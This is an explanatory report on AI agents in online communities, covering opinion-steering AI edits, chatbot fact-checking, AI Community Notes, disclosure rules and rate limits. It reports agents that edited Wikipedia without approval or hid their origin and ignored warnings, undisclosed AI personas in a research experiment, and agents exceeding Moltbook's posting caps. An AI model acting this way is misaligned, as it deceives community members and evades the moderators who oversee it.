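These are counts of diary mentions, so a few participants may have contributed many of them. The participants were also new to the app and mostly under 25. Still, nearly every post on Social.AI gets a reply, often within seconds, so it would look like an excellent community by the usual measure of responsiveness, but one participant wrote that he felt lonelier than when he wasn't using it.

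### How AI editing can shift opinions

An AI editor can move many people's posts in the same direction, even if each person approves the final wording. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models human-written texts on 13 contested topics. They asked the models to improve a post or turn an argument into a post while preserving the original meaning. Classifiers then scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

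All the models shifted opinions on at least some topics, mostly in the same direction. *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the edits tended to favour gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and to oppose atheism and the death penalty. Making a post more enthusiastic could also make it score as more favourable without changing its position. But when the researchers added conservative or other ideological instructions, the scores moved in the expected directions, so the classifiers detected at least some real differences in opinion.

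To estimate what this might do to a whole network, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of how people influence each other. In its simplest form, everyone gives the same weight *λ* to the opinion they started with and the rest to what they read. The editor moves every post part of the way towards a fixed position *ν*. If *x*₀ is the average starting opinion and *x* is the average now, the average after the next round is

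$$x_{\text{next}} = \lambda x_0 + (1-\lambda)\,[\,m x + (1-m)\nu\,]$$

where *m* is the share of the writer's own opinion that survives the edit.

Suppose the average opinion on closing the street is 0.40, and the editor moves each post a tenth of the way towards 0.80. The posts then average 0.44, a shift of 0.04. If people give 30% of the weight to their starting opinion, the average opinion after one round is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.44, or 0.428. People now write their next posts from that position, and the editor moves those posts too. The average eventually settles at about 0.476. The total shift is 0.076, or 1.9 times the original edit. In general, the multiplier is

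$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-m)}$$

so it is larger when people are more easily influenced.

In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, the shift was up to 8.9 times the size of the original bias. The simulations used editing patterns measured from one of the AI models and assumed that 60% of users let it edit everything they wrote on the topic. In the simple model above, a multiplier of 8.9 would require people to give their starting opinions no more than about a tenth of the weight. Many people hold views on abortion or gun control more firmly than that. The study didn't measure whether any real person's opinion changed. The evidence that editing shifts posts is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it shifts what a community believes.

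The platform's instructions to the model can also bias its answers. X has an "Explain this post" button that asks Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, for background. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated it using X's published instructions and tried it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Grok's statements supported the post's position 35% of the time for pro-choice posts and more than half the time for pro-life posts. The researchers then removed the instructions one at a time and traced the difference to an instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives". Without it, they found no statistically significant bias. A forum that installs an assistant can run the same test by giving it matching posts from both sides of a local argument.

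### Chatbots that check facts inside threads

On X, anyone can also tag Grok in a reply to ask whether a post is true, or to ask anything else. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 of these exchanges from March to May 2025. People mostly asked for information or verification. Grok typically answered in under three minutes, but the median answer got only 44 views and no replies. More than three quarters of the users asked only once. A typical answer, right or wrong, therefore has little direct effect on the wider discussion, though it may matter a good deal to the person who asked.

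Accuracy is hard to measure because professional fact-checkers often disagree. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) compared verdicts on 100 posts. Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity, another chatbot on X, agreed with them 57.7% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites newer figures from the same team, based on 188 posts, in which the Grok-3 model agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

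In the newer figures, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker almost as often as another fact-checker would have. It was not necessarily wrong about the 42% of posts where they didn't agree, since the fact-checker may have been wrong or the evidence unclear. Nor do these figures show that Grok is reliable on everything. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes its difficulties when AI-generated footage of fake strikes was circulating. Newer models may do better.

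These answers can change what people believe. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional ones had in earlier studies. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently when told that the answer came from Grok, which did not happen with Perplexity. An assistant's reputation may therefore affect whether both sides of a forum accept its corrections.

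People also use Grok to check posts that turn out to be true. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts to be true. X's other fact-checking system is Community Notes, in which volunteers write short notes about posts and rate each other's notes. It can't help with true posts because X doesn't display notes that confirm a post is accurate, though volunteers had written 2,981 such notes about the posts in the study. Only 3.3% of the posts people asked about carried a visible note of any kind.

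However, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or included a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence. Other members can't easily check an unsourced answer, so it may settle an argument without giving them a good reason to accept it.

### AI-written Community Notes

Community Notes subjects AI-written corrections to more scrutiny, because X shows a note only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI note writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. One model searched for evidence, and another decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. X labelled these notes as AI-written. The system produced 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 notes people wrote about the same posts.

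Raters across the political spectrum gave the AI notes better scores on average than the human notes, though the advantage was smaller among raters on the right. Among those near the political centre, it was about 10 percentage points. The advantage was much smaller when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. In those cases, raters scored the two notes equally 71% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time and preferred the human note 13.2%.

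Yet X displayed 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. Timing probably explains much of this gap. X lets AI writers see a post only after enough users have flagged it, so the AI notes usually came later. They received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, and the scoring system holds back notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones.

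Raters found the AI notes more helpful, but not more accurate. They were more likely to say that the AI notes cited good sources and used neutral language. Raters who found fault with a note called it incorrect about as often whether AI or a person had written it, but 36.6% said an AI note wasn't needed, compared with 25.7% for human notes. The AI often took jokes or opinions literally and corrected them as if they were factual claims.

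Unnecessary notes take up raters' time even if X never displays them, and AI can write far more notes than volunteers can. Li and Bakker cite a May 2026 report that eight AI bots were already writing half of all Community Notes. Some newer notes combine the work of AI and volunteers. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a system in which a model drafts a note, people rate it and suggest changes, and the model revises it. This uses volunteers' knowledge of context, including their ability to recognise a joke, but it still requires enough volunteers who are willing to read the drafts.

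## Deciding which agents may take part and what they must disclose

Two agents may run on the same model, yet one encourages a member nobody had answered to say more while the other fills a busy thread with repetition. A forum therefore needs a way to admit the first and keep out the second. It has four basic choices, which leave volunteers with different kinds of work.

| Policy | What speaks for it | What it costs volunteers |
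|---|---|---|
| Ban agents | It is simple to explain, and any agent is a violation | Searching for hidden agents and hearing appeals from people they removed by mistake |
| Approve one by one | Someone checks that an agent is useful before it posts widely | Reading applications and trial posts |
| Admit with a label | Useful agents get in quickly and readers know what they are | Finding agents without labels and coping with the extra posts |
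| Admit freely | Moderators don't have to judge who is human | Little at the door, but more bad posts to remove later |

Admitting agents freely mostly leaves the judging to readers, who aren't well placed to do it. Gilbert cites a Pew survey in which nearly three quarters of Americans thought it important to be able to tell AI content from human content, but more than half weren't confident that they could.

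### What a ban costs

In October 2026, the moderators of r/opensource, Reddit's general forum for open-source software, banned people from promoting projects that use AI, were made with it or are meant for it. The rule doesn't ban agents, but it shows what can happen when overworked moderators want a rule they can apply quickly. Zorz (2026), in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*, lists the other conditions. A project must be at least a year old, be actively maintained, and have a recognised open-source licence, an existing community and roughly three or more contributors. The person posting needs a Reddit account at least a year old with "significant" contributions. Anyone who tries to post and then asks the moderators for an exception gets a permanent ban. The moderators linked that last rule to an estimated 20 such messages a day, which would take 100 minutes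 at five minutes each.

One developer had maintained a package for nine years without using AI, and more than 300 people had starred it on the code-hosting site GitHub, but it no longer qualified because nobody else had contributed to it. The moderators also told people who don't speak English to "find a different community", because they "cannot distinguish between AI-written and AI-translated" posts. One moderator, who had learned of the changes from automatic notifications, publicly disagreed with the language rule and its wording. More than a dozen commenters asked whether the ban covered the Linux kernel, since its creator, Linus Torvalds, uses AI in his work on it. The moderator who announced the rules replied that there was no "objective" way to apply them.

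The complaints are well founded. The number of contributors shows very little about whether a project uses AI. A minimum age keeps out newly generated software only until it is old enough to qualify. These conditions save moderators time, but they turn away people who have done nothing wrong, and because those people may not ask for exceptions, moderators will rarely hear about their mistakes.

Wikipedia's ban is narrower. More than 40 editors discussed it and overwhelmingly supported it, according to Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026). The earlier guideline prohibited only generating new articles from scratch, while the new one, adopted on March 20, 2026, also covers AI text added to existing articles. Workload was part of the reason. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that reports about language models were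 overwhelming editors. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) describes two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest basic corrections to their own writing, if they review them and the model adds no content of its own, and they may use one to translate whole articles. Wikipedia already prohibited generative AI in 2025 on the talk pages where editors discuss articles, the part of the site most like a forum, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*.

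SiliconANGLE's *Wikipedia cracks down on contributors using AI to generate content* (2026) reports that Wikipedia also tells editors not to judge by writing style alone. Editors can look up a citation, or compare a translation with the original article, without determining who wrote the text. A forum moderator often has nothing similar to check, such as when someone writes that they have lived on a street for ten years and never seen a traffic jam.

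AskHistorians is somewhere between the two. It allows some AI use, its moderators can judge the quality of an answer's history, and people can appeal. But Gilbert writes that the team used to spend its time evaluating expertise and must now evaluate "humanity" as well. Software can do some of the initial review. Reddit's AI-based Rules Hub is optional, and Horne reported in August 2026 that Reddit planned to release it more widely later that year. If a rule depends on whether the poster is human, moderators would do better to have the software flag posts for review than remove them, because of the classifier errors described earlier.

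### Approving agents one at a time

Wikipedia has approved scripted bots individually for many years. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, as it stood in 2024, the process had four steps:

1. The operator, who should be an experienced editor in good standing, describes exactly what the bot will do, how often it will run and whether a person assists it.
2. Other editors comment, and members of a volunteer Bot Approvals Group ask questions.
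3. The group usually allows a short trial. The operator reviews the bot's edits and repairs any damage.
4. The group approves or declines that task. A completely new task usually needs another request.

The bot must have its own account, normally with "Bot" at the end of the name, and a page that identifies the operator's main account. The operator is responsible for everything the bot does and shouldn't use its account to answer messages about it. Administrators can block an unapproved bot immediately. One editor compares approval to a driving licence, which can be revoked and doesn't permit speeding.

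In March 2026, an agent called TomWikiAssist edited articles about AI safety and forecasting and created several new ones without going through this process, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated. The agent then said that it ran on Claude, Anthropic's model, and added a notice to its user page saying so. An editor still blocked it because it had no approval. A second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, disclosed nothing, hid where its connection came from and ignored warnings until editors blocked it too. Disclosure didn't get TomWikiAssist admitted, and operators who expect their agents to be refused have little reason to disclose them.

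An agent is also harder to approve than a scripted bot. Wikipedia approves bots for specific tasks, and it generally prohibits unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context, even spelling corrections. Replying to someone's argument depends far more on context than correcting spelling does, so a forum that copied this policy would exclude almost every agent. A forum could instead approve an agent for one role in one section, such as answering questions about rubbish collection using the council's website. Since an agent's behaviour depends on its model and its standing instructions, a major change to either should require new approval.

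The trial keeps the work of approving agents manageable. On the invented forum, 40 agents write 2,000 posts a day. If reading one takes 20 seconds, checking them all would take volunteers about 11 hours every day. Reading 50 trial posts from each agent would also take about 11 hours, but only once. After that, volunteers can check a small sample of new posts.

The forum must also say plainly that the rule covers agents. On Libera.Chat, a network of chat channels, bots may join a channel only with its operators' permission. Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) reports that people kept connecting agents without permission, and that several wrote to the staff, apparently believing the policy didn't apply to their software. The staff considered making the policy more explicit. Libera.Chat also assumes that a language model may unexpectedly take any action the software around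 it allows. A forum that makes the same assumption would check an agent's permissions as well as its stated purpose. For example, an agent that answers questions about rubbish collection doesn't need permission to vote or send private messages.

### What a disclosure can state

Most labels state only that software runs the account. An operator can disclose more than that:

| Disclosure | What readers can do with it | Weakness |
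|---|---|---|
| The account is automated | Count its posts separately from people's | Doesn't reveal its purpose |
| Who operates it | Complain to someone, and see which agents belong together | Operators can register under several names |
| Which model it runs on | Expect similar errors from agents on the same model | Hard to check, and may change often |
| Whose instructions it follows | Judge whether a company or campaign is behind it | The operator can publish a harmless version |

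Disclosing the operator's name does the most to prevent synthetic consensus. If ten agents support closing the street and all ten are labelled "automated", readers know that no people are speaking, but not whether the agents have ten operators or one. X's *Developer Agreement* requires automated accounts that use its programming interface to show an "Automated" label, and X's setup steps for developers include linking the bot to the account that manages it.

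A forum username is enough for this if moderators can reach the person behind it, so readers don't need the operator's legal name. The username should come from the operator rather than the agent. When the agent TomWikiAssist volunteered what it said was its operator's full name, Wikipedia editors couldn't tell whether it was correct. Wikipedia also has strict rules against revealing people's identities, and it wasn't clear whether anyone was responsible for the agent's disclosure.

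The same agent shows why instructions matter. Editors asked whether its owner had told it to edit Wikipedia. According to Gizmodo, the agent objected to the question on its blog, but also wrote that it had been told to edit, had chosen the articles itself and had made changes without human approval. A label saying "automated" would have conveyed none of this. Wikipedia's bot policy already has a related rule. If other people can direct a bot to make edits, the bot must verify who they are and publicly name whoever requested each edit.

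A site can put an agent's disclosure on its account, on each of its posts, or in a machine-readable field in the data the site sends to other programs. A disclosure on the account covers everything the agent writes, but people may not see it when they read a thread or receive a reply by email. A disclosure on each post is visible where people need it and is more likely to appear in a screenshot. A machine-readable field lets members filter agents out and researchers count them. A site can easily provide all three from one registration.

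Marks inside the text are much less reliable. Since September 2026, Wikipedia's visual editor has warned people who paste text containing hidden data from the major chatbots. The warning will catch someone who pastes carelessly, but anyone can remove the data, and an agent that submits plain text may never include it.

### Reddit's [App] label

Huffman announced Reddit's label on March 25, 2026, in a post headed "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". Help Net Security reports that Reddit marks programs built with its own developer tools as "Developer Platform App" and other automated accounts it has identified or registered as "App". Reddit notified the accounts it had already identified and asked developers to register the rest. Developers who registered before the end of June could be eligible for a bounty for moving their programs to Reddit's platform. According to Social Media Today,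 unlabeled automated accounts that Reddit detects face restrictions and possible bans. If Reddit only suspects that an account is automated, it may ask for confirmation that a person is behind it.

Reports differ on where readers see the label. Social Media Today describes a tag in the username, visible in discussions. Help Net Security writes that Reddit had labelled content posted by apps, and that from March 31 the labels would appear on account profiles instead. If the label is only on the profile, many people will not see it before replying to an agent.

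Accounts that mix human writing with automation are harder to label. PPC Land gives the example of a moderator who writes every comment by hand but uses a short program for repetitive moderation work. That account could receive the label, and readers would wrongly conclude that a machine had written the comments. Huffman acknowledged the difficulty and indicated that Reddit would try to recognise accounts that remain under meaningful human control. Reddit also encourages people to use separate accounts for automation, which is a better solution because nobody then has to decide how much automation warrants the label.

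The label doesn't cover AI-written text that people post themselves, which Huffman called "annoying" but part of how people will communicate. It also doesn't show which model an agent runs on or whose instructions it follows, so a community that wants this information has to ask for it.

### What labels do to readers

Telling people that they are dealing with a bot can make them less willing to cooperate with it. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. Some played with a person and some with a bot, and the researchers told them the truth or lied about which it was. Bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but only when the partners thought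 the bots were human. Players who believed they were facing a bot remained less cooperative even after it had treated them well for many rounds.

A label doesn't seem to weaken an argument in the same way. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an AI model had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, with no significant difference between the groups. About 95% of those who saw a label believed it, so overlooked labels don't explain the result.

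These findings are compatible. A player in the game has to predict what the partner will do next, so the partner's identity matters, but a reader can judge an argument on its merits whoever wrote it. Forum posts contain both arguments and claims that depend on who is writing. Anyone can check the argument "Closing the street would move 300 cars an hour past the school", but "I've lived here for ten years and I'd welcome it" is evidence only if a resident wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues tested single messages that made arguments. They didn't test whether labels help people estimate how many others agree, which is where labels ought to help most.

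People who admit to using AI also lose other people's trust. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with people in various roles, including professors, managers and analysts. Those who disclosed AI use were consistently trusted less than those who said nothing, whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory and however they worded it. But people lost even more trust when a third party exposed their AI use.

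One reason may be that readers assume the label means more than it does. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made, because they assume full AI automation* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that the label lowered belief in headlines and willingness to share them, though only about a third as much as the label "false". Readers took the AI label to mean that AI had written the headline without human supervision. Giving the same "AI" label to agents and to people who only use AI to correct their grammar would therefore mislead readers about the people.

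The mix of people and agents on a site also matters. In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) asked people how much they trusted Airbnb hosts after reading their profiles. People distrusted hosts whose profiles were labelled as AI-written only if they thought they were seeing a mix of profiles written by people and by AI. Most forums with agents also have human members, so people may distrust labelled agents more there than on a site made up only of agents.

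There is less evidence from discussions where many people can see the label and respond. In the closest case, Li and Bakker's test of AI-written Community Notes, raters scored the AI notes higher on average than human notes despite a visible label. But the experiment had no unlabelled AI notes for comparison, so the label might still have lowered the scores. Chakraborty and colleagues didn't label the agents in their student threads, and their experiment is worth repeating with labels to see whether people still answer the agents' questions.

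### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the main disclosure laws in the EU, California and China cover different people and different kinds of deception.

| Law | Whom it binds | What they must disclose | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of AI systems, and people and organisations that use them professionally | That someone is dealing with AI, unless this is obvious; that output is AI-generated, in machine-readable form; and that AI wrote certain published text | Users acting in a purely personal capacity, and published text that someone has reviewed and takes editorial responsibility for |
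| California's bot disclosure law | Anyone who uses a bot to deceive people in California in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election | That the account is a bot | Other kinds of deception, and accounts with substantial human posting |
| China's labelling measures | AI services, platforms and users who post AI-generated content | That content is AI-generated, both visibly and in the file's data | Who operates an agent and whose instructions it follows |

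Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026. The EU's negotiators agreed in May 2026 to give systems already on the market until December 2, 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. The provider, meaning whoever develops a system and offers it or uses it under their own name, must tell people that they are dealing with AI. Professional users must separately label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. A forum that only carries other people's posts is neither a provider nor a user of their agents, so Article 50 doesn't require it to label them. It would have duties for an assistant it ran itself.

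California's law has been in force since July 2019. It would cover a hidden agent that recommends its operator's restaurant, or one that campaigns in a local election. It probably wouldn't cover hidden agents that argue for closing a street if the council will decide without a vote by residents. It doesn't require platforms to find or label bots.

China's rules, which took effect on September 1, 2025, require much more of platforms. A platform must check files for a hidden mark and, if it finds one, tell readers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no mark but the person posting declares that AI made the content, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform finds only other signs of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI-generated. The last label would be risky on a forum, because a classifier's error would become a public accusation against a member.

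None of these laws gives a forum everything it needs. For example, a moderator who wants to know whether five labelled agents have the same operator has to make disclosing the operator a condition of membership.

### If only honest operators use the label

A disclosure rule won't stop people who intend to deceive, because they won't label their agents. The University of Zurich researchers knew that r/changemyview required disclosure and still didn't disclose their AI accounts. Labeling may even help deceivers if readers assume that every unlabeled account belongs to a person.

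The label's usefulness depends on how many operators use it. Agents write half the posts on the invented forum, so without labels, a reader guessing whether an agent wrote a post has an even chance of being right. If 30 of the 40 agents register, 2,500 posts a day remain unlabelled, and 500 of those, or 20%, come from agents. Readers then have reason to trust unlabelled posts more than before, but not completely. If only four agents register, 1,800 of the 3,800 unlabelled posts, or 47%, still come from agents. Readers who assume that a person wrote every unlabelled post would then be wrong almost half the time.

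Research on warnings about false news suggests that some people will make this mistake. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) attached warnings to some false headlines and not others. People were willing to share 36% of the false headlines without a warning, compared with 30% when none of the headlines had one. Presumably they thought someone had checked the headlines without warnings. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked true headlines as verified. Labels for agents may not work in the same way, since a missing label doesn't suggest that anyone has checked the post's accuracy. But a forum can reduce the risk with little effort by publishing its estimate of how many agents are unlabelled and explaining that it hasn't checked whether unlabelled accounts belong to people.

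Labels are still worth having. They let members filter out or give less weight to the agents that honest operators run, and they let moderators calculate the health measures for people alone. Requiring them also makes enforcement simpler. A moderator who finds a hidden agent only has to show that it is an agent, whereas without the rule they may have to show that it did harm. The rule also prevents the operator from claiming to have thought that hiding the agent was acceptable.

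Schilke and Reimann's results suggest that operators lose some trust when they disclose an agent and more when a hidden one is exposed. If exposure loses twice as much trust as disclosure, an operator who cares only about trust does better to disclose when the chance of exposure is above one half. Moderators can increase that chance by looking for hidden agents, and can reduce the trust lost through disclosure by treating labelled agents fairly. Neither measure will influence an operator who can abandon an exposed account and open another.

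### A rule for the invented forum

The invented forum has few enough agents for volunteers to approve them individually, and a label alone wouldn't deal with an agent that is honest but useless. Its rule could combine the two:

1. An agent needs its own account, and a member must register it and answer for what it posts.
2. The operator states the agent's purpose, its model and whose instructions it follows. The forum shows these on the agent's profile with the operator's username.
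3. Every post by the agent carries the words "AI agent, run by" and that username. The site's data includes the same information.
4. The agent starts with 50 trial posts in one section. Moderators then approve or decline it, and a major change of purpose, model or instructions means another trial.
5. Agents don't vote, pose as people or claim personal experiences.
6. Members may use AI to correct or translate their own posts if they read the result and take responsibility for it.
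7. Before removing a suspected hidden agent for good, a moderator asks the account holder for an explanation. A different moderator hears any appeal.

The fifth condition would have excluded the made-up survivors and witnesses in the Zurich experiment, even with labels. It would also require operators to rewrite any persona that reminisces about family holidays.

The sixth needs the most judgment, because people use AI in so many ways. Suppose a member called Ana uses it for her posts about the street:

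| What Ana does | How the forum treats it |
|---|---|
| She writes a comment and accepts a model's spelling corrections | Her own post, with no label |
| She writes in Polish, has a model translate it and checks the result | Her own post, and she may add the Polish original |
| She gives a model her opinion, and it supplies five paragraphs of reasons that she reads and posts | Her own post, with a note that AI drafted the reasons |
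| A program drafts 50 replies a day, and she approves each one after a glance | An agent |
| A program chooses threads and replies while she is asleep | An agent |

The first case follows Wikipedia's exception for corrections that add no content. In the second, the original lets other Polish speakers check the translation and gives moderators evidence besides the style of the English. The original isn't proof, because a model can write the Polish too, but asking for it is much fairer than telling Ana to find another community.

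In the third, readers might think that Ana had worked out the reasons herself. The note should say "drafted with AI and checked by me", since readers tend to take "AI-generated" to mean that nobody checked the text. She may still lose some trust, and many people in her position will leave the note out. Moderators usually can't prove that someone used AI, so the forum should encourage the note without punishing its absence. Moderators can deal with false claims and invented sources whoever wrote the post.

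The fourth is an agent because the human review is only nominal. Wikipedia may similarly treat very fast, semi-automated editing as a bot's work even if a person makes every edit. Reading fifty 80-word comments takes about 17 minutes at an ordinary speed, so if Ana's replies keep appearing ten seconds apart in different threads, she can't be reading both the threads and the drafts. The moderator can then ask her to register the program without deciding who wrote the replies.

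## Limiting how much agents can post

Even if the moderators of the invented forum approve and label all 40 agents, those agents will still write half of its posts. To change that, the moderators need a rate limit, a cap on how many posts, replies or votes an account may make in a given time. Software can enforce a rate limit without judging whether a post is any good or who wrote it. But the limit applies to each account separately, so one operator can get around it by opening as many accounts as the site allows.

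### What a limit protects

Suppose the forum allows each agent five posts a day. The agents' output drops from 2,000 posts to 200, and their share of all posts drops from half to 9%. Readers have far fewer agent posts to get through to find what other people wrote. Moderators who spend 20 seconds checking each agent post need about 67 minutes a day instead of 11 hours.

The cap also makes people more likely to get replies from each other. Suppose people write 2,000 posts a day, and 1,000 of those are replies, each to a different post picked at random. Without agents, a person's post has a 50% chance of getting a reply from another person. If agents add 2,000 posts, half of the replies go to agents and the chance drops to 25%. The cap raises it to 45%. Real members don't choose at random, though, and if they skip posts labeled "AI agent", they lose fewer replies to agents even without the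 cap.

A cap removes useful posts too. In the student threads described earlier, most people got no reply when no agents took part. The forum can keep some of the benefit of agent replies by letting agents reply only to posts that nobody has answered for, say, six hours.

### The token bucket

A common way to enforce a limit is the token bucket. Each account has an imaginary bucket of tokens, and each post uses one up. The moderators choose the bucket's capacity, *b*, and the rate *r* at which it refills. Whenever an account tries to post, the software takes these steps:

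1. It works out how much time has passed since it last updated the bucket.
2. It adds the tokens due for that time, but never more than the bucket can hold.
3. If the bucket contains at least one token, it removes one and publishes the post.
4. Otherwise it refuses the post, or holds it until a token is available.

For a limit of five posts a day, the forum might set the capacity to five and add a token every 4.8 hours. An agent with a full bucket could then do this:

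| Time | Tokens available | Posts attempted | Posts published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Monday, 10:00 | 0.21 | 1 | 0 |
| Monday, 14:00 | 1.04 | 1 | 1 |
| Tuesday, 9:00 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The agent has published ten posts in 24 hours, twice the supposed limit. The most it can publish in any period of length *t* is *b* + *rt*, where *b* is the bucket's capacity and *r* is its refill rate. Here that is 5 + 5. Over 30 days the difference hardly matters, because the maximum is 155 posts instead of 150. But the agent could post five replies in one thread before anyone else has read it. Reducing the capacity to one prevents this and leaves a maximum of six posts in 24 hours. People need a larger capacity than agents, since many visit once in the evening and answer several posts in one sitting.

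### What to count

A daily cap doesn't control where the posts go. On Moltbook, *Interaction Theater* (2026) found an agent that had commented 1,002 times on a single post. In about a fifth of the cases where an agent commented on a post, it did so more than once. A forum can therefore combine several caps:

| What the forum caps | What this prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | One agent filling the forum | All of its posts can go into one thread |
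| Replies per thread | One agent taking over a conversation | It can still appear in every thread |
| Votes | Agents deciding what people read first | Agents can still praise a comment in their replies |
| Share of the page | Agents crowding out people | Hidden agents don't count towards the share |

Muchnik and colleagues found that early up-votes attract more up-votes, so the cap on agents' votes has to be very low. The invented forum's rule already sets it at zero for labelled agents.

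Unlike the other caps, the cap on agents' share of a page limits how many of their comments readers see there. If a page has room for 20 comments, the software can show at most two by agents and put the others behind a link, whether the forum has 40 labelled agents or 4,000. Moderators still have to deal with all the comments behind the link.

### Limits in use

Published limits vary widely, partly because sites set them for different reasons. Reddit lets each app with free access to its programming interface make 100 requests a minute, averaged over ten minutes, according to Data365's *Reddit API Rate Limits in 2026*. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) reports roughly the same limit for Moltbook's interface. From January 31, 2026, Moltbook also limited each agent to 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart, and from February 8 it limited each new agent to three posts and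 20 comments in its first 24 hours. On the chat service Discord, moderators can turn on a "slow mode" that makes each member wait from five seconds to six hours between messages.

Software that used every opportunity could post very different amounts under these limits:

| Limit | Most it would allow in a day on its own |
|---|---|
| 100 interface requests a minute | 72,000 replies, if each takes one request to read and one to post |
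| Discord's shortest wait, 5 seconds | 17,280 messages |
| Moltbook's gap of 20 seconds | 4,320 comments |
| Moltbook's daily cap | 100 comments |
| Moltbook's cap for new agents | 3 posts and 20 comments |
| Discord's longest wait, 6 hours | 4 messages |

API rate limits mainly protect a site's servers, so moderators can't rely on them to protect readers. Short waits between posts also do little to limit agents. A five-second wait calms an argument between people, who would otherwise type in bursts, but a program can still post every five seconds all night.

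Under the 2024 version of Wikipedia's bot policy, approved bots should instead run slowly enough for editors to review their edits when necessary, except on the most urgent tasks. A forum can likewise base its cap on how many posts people can check. If volunteers on the invented forum have an hour a day between them to read agents' posts, and each post takes 20 seconds, they can check 180 a day. Divided among 40 agents, that is 4.5 posts each, close to the cap of five.

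### What happened when Moltbook added caps

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, used archived copies of Moltbook's rules to date each change, then compared activity in the week before with the week after. When Moltbook introduced caps for new agents, the average number of first-day actions fell by 88%, from 32.91 to 3.96. The researchers conclude that hard limits work.

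The details make this less certain. New agents averaged 3.57 posts on their first day despite a cap of three, so either some agents got past the cap or the researchers' "first day" didn't match Moltbook's. The average number of actions other than posts fell from about 29 to 0.4, which the cap alone can't explain, because the rules still allowed 20 comments. The newcomers may have been a different kind of agent, since a few days later Moltbook's posts surged to almost 149,000 in a day while comments fell below 10,000.

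The number of new agents also rose, from 24,478 in the week before the change to 68,629 in the week after. Multiplying these counts by the average number of first-day posts per new agent gives a total of about 93,000 posts before the change and 245,000 after, so the limit on each account did not keep the total down.

Moltbook's earlier cap of 100 comments a day had no visible effect on the site as a whole, and some agents seem to have ignored it. The busiest agent still active at the end of the 40-day study had made 58,995 posts and comments, an average of at least 1,475 a day, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between them. Another agent, eudaemon_0, wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days, and *Autoreflection* (2026) found that 48% of the gaps between them were shorter than five seconds. Its fastest comments date from the day before the cap, so not all of its comments broke the rule. Moltbook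 did enforce some limits, at least later. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), agents that reached a limit kept running on schedule but produced nothing visible.

The largest drop in posting across the whole site came after Moltbook changed its instructions to agents. Around March 1, it rewrote the checklist that its agents download every 30 minutes and added "Do NOT post just because it's been a while." Daily posts fell by 48%, from 33,868 to 17,616, though the study covered only four days after the rewrite was first archived. Zerhoudi and colleagues count this as a hard constraint, but it is an instruction rather than a cap, and it came with many other changes to the checklist. A forum whose agents take their instructions from their own operators can't count on the same result, so its own software has to refuse the extra posts.

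### What WhatsApp's forwarding limits show

There is more evidence about limits on people, mostly described as friction, which means making an action slower or harder. WhatsApp originally let users forward a message to 256 contacts or groups at once, then reduced this to 20 and later to five. In April 2020, it said that earlier limits had reduced forwarding by 25% worldwide, and announced that users could forward a message that had already been forwarded many times to only one chat at a time. Within about two weeks, it reported a 70% drop in these messages, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020). Both figures are the company's own before-and-after comparisons, and the second comes from the first months of the pandemic, when people's habits were changing quickly.

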